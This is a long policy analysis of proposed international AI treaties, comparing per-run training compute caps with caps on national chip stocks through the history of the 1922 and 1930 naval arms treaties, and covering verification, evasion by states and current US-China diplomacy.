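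By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft lets people keep using them, since anyone can download many of them and no government could recall every copy. The lower limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop developers from greatly improving these models through further training.

Before a run in the monitored range, a developer must show the treaty's technical body all its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

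The draft also defines how to count operations. Most AI chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. The draft counts either every operation or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the total by switching to a less precise format.

The limits would apply to every member country, but the United States and China would control them. These two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council, and each would have a veto, so either could block a permanent change that raised or lowered the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

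### How the cluster rule supports the run limit

Inspectors can't check the size of a training run unless they know which chips it used and for how long. The draft therefore also requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to be in a facility that the country has declared and that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

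The rule leaves small clusters unmonitored because they would take too long to break the run limit. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives:

- 16 × 989 × 10¹² = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

Chips don't reach their rated speed in real training, partly because they wait for data from memory and from each other. At 50 percent of rated speed, the same run would take four years. Scher and colleagues also assume 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic. They get two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

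On their assumptions, clusters of different sizes would take this long to reach each threshold:

| H100s in the cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours |

The cluster rule supports the main limit well, since few people would spend two years on a secret run that would be out of date by the end. It does much less for the limit on further training. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could break that limit in less than eleven weeks by training an existing model with more than 10²³ additional FLOP.

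A developer might also try to spread a run over many small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on the same task. It also limits their combined memory to make distributed training harder.

Another way around the rule is to hide a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How to Catch a GPU*, noting that 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. By the table above, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could break the main limit in 12 days. Satellites would miss many clusters that matter, so the rule depends heavily on tracing chips through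 sales records, factory monitoring and informers.

More efficient training methods would also weaken the rule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, or less than a month on 16 H100s. The draft therefore also bans some AI research. Without the ban, governments would have to keep lowering the cluster limit until it reached consumers' computers.

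### Whether the draft caps a country's chips

Articles V to VII contain the draft's main rules on chips, and none of them sets a ceiling on a country's total.

Article V gives each country 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and list them in a register. The register must include the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where possible, and the country must update it at least every 90 days. The country must also give two weeks' notice before moving chips and get approval. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies that the owner has destroyed it. But the number of chips in the register can grow without limit.

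Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory to the declared facility. Factories that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. Sales between member countries are approved by default, so a member could buy as many chips as it could afford. The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter, because a country could join the agreement, build up its own factories and then leave.

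Article VII covers chip use. Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check that a facility is not doing banned training. If the inspectors can't be sure, the owner has to switch the chips off. The technical body may also limit how fast chips run or how quickly they exchange data, to make banned training easier to recognise.

A paragraph in Article VI, the closest the draft comes to a cap on chip stocks, lets the Executive Council limit "total annual production of AI chips". This is meant to stop countries from building up so much capacity that one of them could leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". But it is optional, has no number, and needs both American and Chinese consent. It would slow the growth of the world's chip supply but would not set any country's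 share.

The lack of a ceiling matters most inside the declared facilities. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours on the same assumptions as before, so only monitoring would keep it within the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger, and write that if governments dismantled the existing chips and factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They rejected this option so that people could keep using existing AI models.

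### Two precedents from 1922

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty twice. They first use it as a precedent for setting a limit below the existing maximum, because its displacement limits made navies scrap dozens of capital ships.

The scrapping is a better precedent for a cap on chip stocks, which the draft doesn't have, than for a cap on each training run. It came from the fleet ceilings and the lists of named ships, not from the limit of 35,000 tons per ship. Britain kept *Hood*, which was well over that limit, and scrapped many smaller ships. The per-ship limit did rule out larger ships already under construction, which is closer to what the draft would do to training runs.

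The 1922 treaty's second use is as a precedent for declared inventories. It listed each country's capital ships with their tonnage, and the parties agreed to report replacements. This fits the proposed chip register well, although the naval treaty had no inspectors. Scher and colleagues think such examples show that countries can agree to similar terms, not that the terms will work.

### Other drafts and their numbers

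*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation used to train AI, to keep it from becoming too powerful, and on the computation used to run it, to keep it from operating too quickly. Governments would impose the caps through law and through security features built into the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten list Aguirre's training cap as 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the one in the Scher draft. His cap on speed is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would need a licence to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The speed cap uses the same unit as a chip-stock cap, but it limits how fast each AI system can run, so a country could have many systems that each stayed below it.

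*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has the same training cap as Aguirre's plan, 10²⁷ FLOP, but its speed cap is a tenth of Aguirre's. If the speed caps also applied to training, a run at the maximum speed would take about 116 days to reach the training cap under Aguirre's plan and just over three years under Miotti's. Miotti's speed cap would therefore do much more to support the training cap.

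A separate draft treaty for a global compute cap uses the same 10²⁴ FLOP limit as Scher and colleagues but applies it more broadly. It would prohibit member states and everyone within them from developing, possessing or using a model above the limit. Taken literally, that would outlaw the existing models that the Scher draft lets people keep. States would also have to regulate models above 10²¹ FLOP and report where they have large concentrations of advanced chips, but they could hold any number of chips.

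That treaty defines FLOP as operations in 32-bit arithmetic and doesn't specify how to count the 16-bit and 8-bit operations that developers often use. Member states would review the main limit at a yearly conference in Geneva. They would still have to negotiate the creation of a new international agency to adjust both limits.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to combining the two kinds of cap. It proposes a limit on training runs, which Koopmanschap and Barten give as 10²⁵ FLOP, and quotas on chip production and on the use of computing power. A panel of experts would regularly revise the training limit, and regulators could change it quickly. One sign that the limit needed lowering would be a model that matched earlier ones on broad tests of ability with less computation.

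*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes Plan A, a deal in which the United States, China and other countries delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the plan's rules for chips. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and data centres that train AI would publish the size of their training runs. Either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips remotely. The list does not include a limit on how many chips a country may hold.

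The nearest official example of a cap on national holdings is the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited most countries to importing about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. The rule set no such quota for close allies and placed much tighter restrictions on countries such as China. It was an American export control rather than an agreement between countries, and the US government rescinded it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

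No known draft clearly pairs a numerical ceiling on each country's chips with a cap on each training run. The production quotas proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues could lead to such a ceiling if governments divided the permitted output among countries. Governments would then have to agree on each country's share, which was the hardest part of the naval negotiations.

### What governments and companies had agreed by November 2026

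The United States and China are talking about AI, but there is no sign that they are negotiating either kind of cap. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House expected it to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

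US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the US-China AI dialogue in a speech reported by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Besides a warning channel, he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. He didn't mention limits on chips or training in the quoted remarks.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this was not in any written statement from the talks. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such restrictions affect how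 many chips China can get, but China has not agreed to them and they do not limit American holdings.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its development. Trump rejected the idea within days because he wanted to stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, adds that Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. Later that month, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* describes the accord's four main points, none of which caps chips or training runs.

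Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Japan objected to the naval ratios for much the same reason. Salib also argues that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

An essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is the closest a large AI company has come to proposing a per-run cap. He wants developers to agree on common limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity limit applies to the trained model, not the computation used to train it, so more efficient training would not loosen it as it loosens a FLOP limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry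 limits on AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki gave no number or starting date.

Researchers have also proposed limiting the share of its computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts this share from 66 percent to 20 percent, with much of the rest going to serving customers. The 1930 treaty similarly limited the share of destroyer tonnage in large ships, but it also capped each navy's total destroyer tonnage, while this proposal limits only the share. Dean and Larsen think their basic accounting method would be too easy to cheat, but stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent.

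The table compares the proposals and the diplomatic position by the two kinds of cap.

| Proposal | Cap on one training run | Ceiling on a country's chips | Other limits or duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training | None in the chip articles | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; optional limit on yearly chip production |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | None known | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
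| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | None known | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Global compute cap treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | None | Reporting of large chip concentrations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None known | Quotas on chip production and computing use |
| *AI 2040* | None known | None known | Chip registration, inspection and remote halting |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | None | Import quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for most countries | Export licences |
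| Pachocki's proposal | Perplexity limit, with no number yet | None | Safety milestone before developers may cross the limit |
| Dean and Larsen | None known | None known | Share of a company's computing spent on more capable AI |
| US-China dialogue | None announced | None announced | Warning channel for incidents |

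## What the naval cases imply for pairing a chip-stock cap with a per-run cap

No known draft clearly combines the two caps, so there is no direct evidence of how AI developers would behave under both. The naval treaties show how navies behaved under a similar pair of limits and under a per-ship limit alone.

### The naval cases compared

| Ships and years | Limits | What navies did | Other likely causes |
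|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922–36 | Fleet ceiling and ship limit | The three largest navies began only *Nelson* and *Rodney* | Building holiday, tight budgets |
| Carriers, 1922–36 | Fleet ceiling and ship limit | The United States built some carriers far below the maximum size | Cost, little experience of carriers |
| Cruisers, 1922–30 | Ship limit | Navies built nearly all heavy cruisers to the maximum and competed over numbers | Money and rivalry shifted from battleships |
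| Cruisers, 1930–36 | Ship limit, plus fleet ceilings for three navies | Those three navies largely stopped adding heavy cruisers but built large light ones | The Depression |
| All classes, from 1937 | Ship limit | Navies built more ships, and the battleship limit rose within 18 months | Fear of war |

In these cases, navies usually built ships to the maximum size when only individual ships were limited. When the fleet's total tonnage was also capped, a bigger ship left less tonnage for others, and some navies chose smaller ships.

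American carriers and cruisers of the late 1920s give the cleanest comparison, because the same navy designed both and asked the same Congress to fund them. The treaty limited the size of each ship in both classes, but it capped total tonnage for carriers but not for cruisers. In 1927, the General Board wanted carriers of about half the maximum size, while the navy was planning its cruisers at the full 10,000 tons. The comparison isn't perfect, because cost gave the navy another reason to want smaller carriers.

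Four other influences make it hard to tell how much the limits did:

- **Cost.** Governments were already looking for savings in 1921. Costlow points out that since 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to plan for no great war within ten years. Japan's chief delegate, Tomosaburo Kato, privately thought his country had no chance of completing its planned fleet and wanted an excuse to drop it. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* likewise describes the conference as a way for Japan to gain security without paying for new battleships.
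- **The Depression.** It began just before the 1930 treaty added fleet ceilings for cruisers. France and Italy had no such ceilings but also stopped adding heavy cruisers.
- **The building holiday.** It would have stopped most battleship construction even without the other limits, and it encouraged navies to spend on cruisers instead.
- **Politics.** Governments that want to save money and avoid a race are more likely to sign treaties, and also more likely to build few ships without one. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tripartite Arms Control* stresses that the domestic politics behind the 1922 agreement no longer exist. In the late 1930s the reverse happened, and the fleet ceilings lapsed just as governments began to prepare for war.

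The naval record is therefore better evidence about ship size than about how many ships navies would have built, or how much they would have spent, without the treaties.

### Do limits just move the competition elsewhere?

Many historians think the treaty mostly moved the naval race to other types of ship, although Hughes claimed in 1922 that it "absolutely ends" the race. *The Urge to Compete* (Gray 1974) quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who wrote that the treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines". Costlow cites the naval historians Stephen Roskill, who thought the conference had ensured that cruisers would become much larger and better armed, and Sadao Asada, who wrote that Japan meant its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. The three largest navies did build almost no battleships during the building holiday, so Arms Control Wonk goes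 too far in calling it "a fiction".

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) offered a general theory of this effect. In a quantitative race, countries add more of the weapons they already have, and in a qualitative race they replace them with better ones. Huntington argued that limiting numbers pushes countries towards better weapons, while limiting innovation pushes them towards larger numbers.

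He thought the second result was more dangerous. He compared a quantitative race to a marathon, in which the richer or more determined country slowly pulls ahead and its rival may decide to fight before it is too late. Such a race also takes more and more of the public's money and manpower. A qualitative race is more like a series of sprints, because each new weapon gives the country that is behind a fresh start. It need not increase spending, either. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though Britain introduced a revolutionary battleship, the *Dreadnought*, in between.

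The naval treaties partly fit this theory. Drawing on Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others, an editor's note in the Federation of American Scientists' 1987 reprint of the essay classifies the Anglo-American naval race as both quantitative and qualitative until 1921, but only quantitative from 1922 to 1930. Huntington's theory predicts this for cruisers, which had a limit on each ship but no fleet ceiling. But the classification is too simple, because navies were also doubling the size of their cruisers. A ship limit restricts quality only once designers reach it, and in 1922 the cruiser limit was far above the size of most cruisers.

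Others emphasise what the treaties achieved. Hoffman's article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) presents them as arms control that benefited every side. The National Interest's *A New Washington Naval Conference* argues that they restrained the Japanese navy from 1922 to 1936, which is true of its battleships but much less true of its cruisers and destroyers. States can also divert competition deliberately. An article in War on the Rocks describes how the United States used arms control to limit areas of Soviet strength while it competed in others.

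Jeremy Stone, who led the federation, rejected Huntington's conclusion in a reply printed with the essay. He thought decades of competition to build better weapons would create a constant risk of a war nobody wanted. He also doubted that the weaker country would always be content with catching up, since it might pull ahead and use its lead.

Huntington's theory is more useful for AI as a prediction than as advice. A chip-stock cap limits quantity, and it would push developers to get more from each chip. A per-run cap is meant to limit quality, and it would push them towards more runs and more chips. But Huntington preferred limits on quantity because he wanted to prevent war between two countries. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent the technology from becoming too capable, so for them a race in quality is the greater danger. The AI race has also been expensive. Lamberth and Scharre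 report in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the computation used to train leading models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022, and that the cost of large runs rose steeply.

### How many runs a stock of chips allows

Under the battleship limits, the number of full-size ships was simply the fleet ceiling divided by the ship limit: 525,000 ÷ 35,000 = 15. The calculation for AI also includes time:

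**Runs per year = stock × speed × utilisation × time ÷ per-run cap**

Stock is the number of H100-equivalents, and speed is the number of operations each can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Time is the number of seconds in a year.

Take a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 is rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips reach 40 percent of that and work on training all year, their total is:

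100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ = about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is enough for twelve runs a year at the per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Without that cap, the country could put all the computation into one run twelve times as large. The table varies the per-run cap and keeps everything else the same.

| Per-run cap (FLOP) | Full-size runs per year | Time for one run using every chip |
|---|---|---|
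| 10²⁴ | about 1,250 | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | about 125 | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 12 | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 1 | 293 days |

Doubling the stock would double the number of runs but not change the maximum size of each. The country could also do its twelve runs at once, with about 8,300 chips on each, and finish them all after nearly a year.

These figures are upper bounds for this stock, because a real country would use many of its chips for other work. If half the chips served customers, the country could do six runs a year rather than twelve.

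### What each cap would encourage

The following predictions are inferences from the naval cases and the arithmetic, since no source works through them for AI.

With only a per-run cap, the maximum would probably become the standard size for leading models, as 10,000 tons did for cruisers. A developer that stopped well short of it would save money but risk having a weaker model than its rivals. Countries would also keep buying chips, since more chips would let them train more models, run more experiments and serve more users.

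A per-run cap alone would favour whichever country had more chips, because the other country could not make up for having fewer models by training a bigger one. Japan gave a similar reason in 1937 for refusing a limit on guns without a limit on fleets.

With only a chip-stock cap, countries would have to choose between a few large runs and many small ones, as the US Navy had to choose between a few large carriers and many small ones. Some might train smaller models. But if one very capable model were worth more than several weaker ones, the cap would encourage countries to put most of their chips into one long run. The US Navy moved toward larger carriers after 1927, when it decided that 13,800 tons was too small.

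A chip-stock cap indirectly limits the size of a training run, because developers will only spend so long on one. If no developer will train a model for more than four months, 100,000 H100-equivalents can produce a run of at most about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A larger stock or a willingness to train for longer would raise that maximum.

A chip-stock cap would also give countries a reason to find computing power that didn't count toward it. If the treaty exempted weak chips, manufacturers might design chips just below the threshold, much as Japan designed the 600-ton Chidori class. Countries might also build data centres with power and cooling but no AI chips, ready to be filled quickly after leaving the agreement. Japan's convertible tenders served a similar purpose.

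The pair would close the most obvious gaps. The per-run cap would stop a country from putting its whole stock into one enormous run, and the chip-stock cap would stop it from doing an unlimited number of smaller ones. But it would leave at least three ways to make AI more capable:

- **Better algorithms.** Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. A fixed per-run cap would therefore allow more capable models every year.
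- **Heavy use of trained models.** A finished model can often solve harder problems when it has more computation to work on each one. A per-run cap would not restrict this, though a chip-stock cap would limit how much of it a country could do at once.
- **Training across sites.** Developers can divide a run among several data centres, so inspectors might see several small runs instead of one large one. The treaty would need a rule for adding up the parts.

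Agreeing on a chip-stock cap would probably be harder than agreeing on a per-run cap, because it would need a share for each country, whereas the same per-run cap could apply to every country. Huntington observed that the stronger side in an arms race usually proposes to freeze the existing ratio, while the weaker side demands equality or deep cuts by everyone. Britain wanted a naval agreement with Germany between 1905 and 1912, and the Germans saw this as an attempt to lock in Britain's lead. China could easily respond the same way to an American proposal to freeze chip stocks.

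### Where the comparison with ships breaks down

Gray warns in *An Approach to Naval Arms Control* that ideas about arms control have no meaning outside their historical and geographical setting. Chips and ships differ in at least four ways that affect how the caps would work.

**Training runs can reuse the same chips.** Every battleship counted against the fleet ceiling for as long as it existed, whereas a training run uses chips for a few weeks and then frees them for the next run. The country in the example could have 24 models at the maximum size after two years, and 60 after five, without ever exceeding either cap. The two caps together therefore limit how fast a country can produce models, but not how many it can accumulate.

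In this respect, chips are more like shipyards than ships. The naval treaties limited what the yards could build but not the number or size of the yards. No source makes this comparison either, but it suggests that a chip-stock cap would restrict a country's productive capacity more directly than the fleet ceilings did.

Anyone with a trained model's files can copy it, whereas a navy that wanted a second *Nelson* had to build one. Lamberth and Scharre report that open-source equivalents of two leading models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months. Meta's LLaMA leaked onto the internet. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that limits on computation work best during training, because using a finished model takes far fewer chips.

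Copying also makes violations harder to undo. The naval treaties could require a country to scrap a battleship, and the other countries could check that it had, but nobody can be sure that a country has deleted every copy of a model. Daley (2026) therefore argues in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors must detect a banned run before it ends. If they find it only after the developer has copied the model, they can report what happened but can't warn anyone in time to stop it.

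**Chips have civilian uses.** A country that gave up battleships lost little except military power and shipyard jobs. A chip-stock cap would do much more harm outside the military, because chips also run commercial services, medical research and ordinary business software. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo some useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A per-run cap would interfere less with everyday uses, because most of them rely on models that are already trained.

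The effect of a cap depends on how the treaty defines what it counts. Standard displacement, the measure used in the Washington Treaty, left out fuel, which could weigh thousands of tons. Counting FLOP raises a similar problem when developers use lower-precision arithmetic. If a treaty counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, a developer could run twice as many under the same cap as if each counted in full.

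A treaty would also have to define a single run. A developer might train a model in two stages and call them separate runs, or use one model to produce training data for another and not count the computation that took. Such accounting would resemble Britain's claim that the protective water in *Nelson* and *Rodney* was not part of their standard load. Unlike standard displacement, FLOP can be recorded automatically during the run, but inspectors would still need to know that the records were genuine and covered every chip.

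### Existing models, Hood and the 3,000-ton rule

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models that already exceed the limit they propose, much as the Washington treaty let Britain keep *Hood*. Their examples are DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

*Hood* gave Britain an advantage that no other party could lawfully copy. Models that anyone can download don't give one country that kind of advantage, because every country can use them. But the exception would preserve the advantage that a company's private models provide.

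The draft's limit on further training resembles the rule that let navies add 3,000 tons to an old battleship. Both let owners improve what they have without making it much more powerful. The draft allows less than 10²³ FLOP of further training, or 2.5 percent of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. The 3,000 tons was 7 percent of *Hood*'s displacement and a larger share of any smaller ship's.

We can't judge from these percentages which rule is stricter, because a small amount of well-chosen training can greatly improve a model. The naval rule also specified what the extra weight was for, but the United States interpreted that restriction loosely and Japan violated it.

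Two of the naval disputes suggest questions for an AI treaty. The battleship rule applied to the total weight added to each ship, so a treaty on AI should say whether several rounds of further training count together. The naval treaty also did not mention gun elevation, so navies could increase the range of old guns without replacing them. Developers can similarly improve an old model without further training, by giving it better software tools or more time to work on each problem.

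### The R Street objection: nothing in AI is like tonnage

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports talks with China but opposes any binding agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." It says that the number of parameters in a model (the internal numbers that training adjusts) reveals little about what the model can do, and that outsiders could not tell a research programme that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it.

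R Street also argues that treaties favour whoever breaks or leaves them. For example, Japan left the naval treaties openly, and the countries that stayed had organised their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built a huge weapons programme, while countries that obeyed the treaty restricted their own. R Street prefers talks, voluntary standards and a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

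The claim about tonnage is the weaker of the two. The AI drafts count FLOP rather than parameters, and often require countries to register chips. Tonnage was also a poor measure of what some ships, especially carriers, could do. Navies used it because they could define it and roughly check it, and because bigger ships were usually stronger.

Lamberth and Scharre recommend the same approach for military AI. They suggest limiting physical features such as a weapon's size, weight or computing hardware, because outsiders usually can't see its software. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile rather than only those with nuclear warheads, because inspectors could identify a missile more easily than its warhead.

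R Street's account of Japan is partly right. The ship limit still bound the United States and Britain for nearly eight months after Japan started *Yamato*. But Japan had given two years' notice, the fleet ceilings had lapsed by then, and money and politics had held back the other two navies at least as much as the treaties had.

An AI treaty would be more vulnerable to a sudden exit than the naval treaties were. A battleship took about four years to build, but the country in the example could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP 293 days after leaving. With a million H100-equivalents, it would need only 29 days, which is less than the three months' notice the 1936 treaty required before a party could exceed its limits on ships.

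The best argument for adding a chip-stock cap to a per-run cap is that a per-run cap stops restraining a country the moment it leaves the agreement, while a country with fewer chips would still need time to get more. Scher and colleagues propose an optional limit on chip production with the same danger in mind. A country could still prepare hidden chips or factories before it left, so a chip-stock cap would not solve the problem, but it would give the others more time to respond.

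### The Dodge and Hochberg objection: AI does not suit counting and capping

Michaela Dodge is a defence researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like an industrial base, and that negotiators wrongly treat it as a weapon that inspectors can count and governments can cap. Countries compete over chips, factories, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg claim that inspections and ceilings won't work for any of these.

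In their example, a single model writes a legal brief in the morning, a fraudulent email at noon and a protein design in the evening. An inspector would see the same model running on the same chips each time.

They also think a treaty would hurt the United States more than China. American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese government could let its own companies cheat. They compare such cheating to Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty, which other governments knew about but did not punish. They add that China would benefit if everyone slowed down, because it is behind in chips and leading models.

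Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and access to cloud computing, rather than pursue a treaty. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026) argues against arms control more broadly, using examples from the past century.

A note at the end of the article says that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing the argument about counting and capping. The ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of the authors, and the authors edited the text. The argument can still be right, but its factual claims need the same checking as any other source's.

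The objection about uses is correct, but it isn't a reason to reject either cap. A chip-stock cap would limit total computing capacity, and a per-run cap would limit how much of that capacity could be used to train one model. Neither would regulate whether someone uses a model for legal work or fraud.

The claim that chips can't be inspected or capped is harder to defend, partly because Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on tracking them. A government can't keep chips from China unless it knows where they go. They admit that this is difficult, citing a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with lying about where servers containing Nvidia chips were going, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that tried to rent restricted chips through cloud services. These examples show that tracking is weak today, which is a problem for a treaty as well as for export controls.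 But a treaty could at least give inspectors access to data centres in both countries, which export controls do not.

### How far inspectors could count chips and runs

New chips are fairly easy to track because they come from a small number of suppliers, so inspectors could watch a few factories instead of searching the whole world for each chip. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processor chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips.

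Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, but not to a particular company. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed just 15 percent of the total, although it was looking only for large sites that it could verify from public sources.

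Inspectors would not need to find every chip. Lamberth and Scharre think controls can work even if some chips escape, because a violator has to gather many of them to train a leading model. Similarly, a navy could hide some extra weight on a battleship but had great difficulty hiding a whole battleship in peacetime. But the argument gets weaker as the per-run cap falls, because a smaller hidden cluster could then exceed the cap.

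Daley also thinks training computation is reasonable to monitor for now. He considers an agreement milder than a cap, in which the United States and China would have to declare large runs but could still carry them out. A large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished.

His main concern is what else inspectors would learn. The same data centre may do commercial work, intelligence analysis and military research. Records that confirm the size of a run might also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, or how a company trains its models. If a country restricts access because it fears spying, the other side becomes less certain that the country is obeying the agreement and demands more access. Better analysis tools could make this worse, because they would help inspectors extract secrets as well as detect cheating.

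How much certainty verification must provide is partly a political question. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

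R Street is wrong that AI has nothing to count, and Dodge and Hochberg overstate the difficulty of counting chips. But three of their objections still hold. Small hidden clusters could escape inspection, a country with many chips could leave the agreement and train a much larger model within months, and governments might not punish a violation even if they found one.

The last problem is that countries may not respond to a violation they know about, however well they can count. When *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar in 1936, the British learned that the ship was well over the limit and said nothing. Daley suggests that countries should agree in advance on what counts as a serious violation and what will follow, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.
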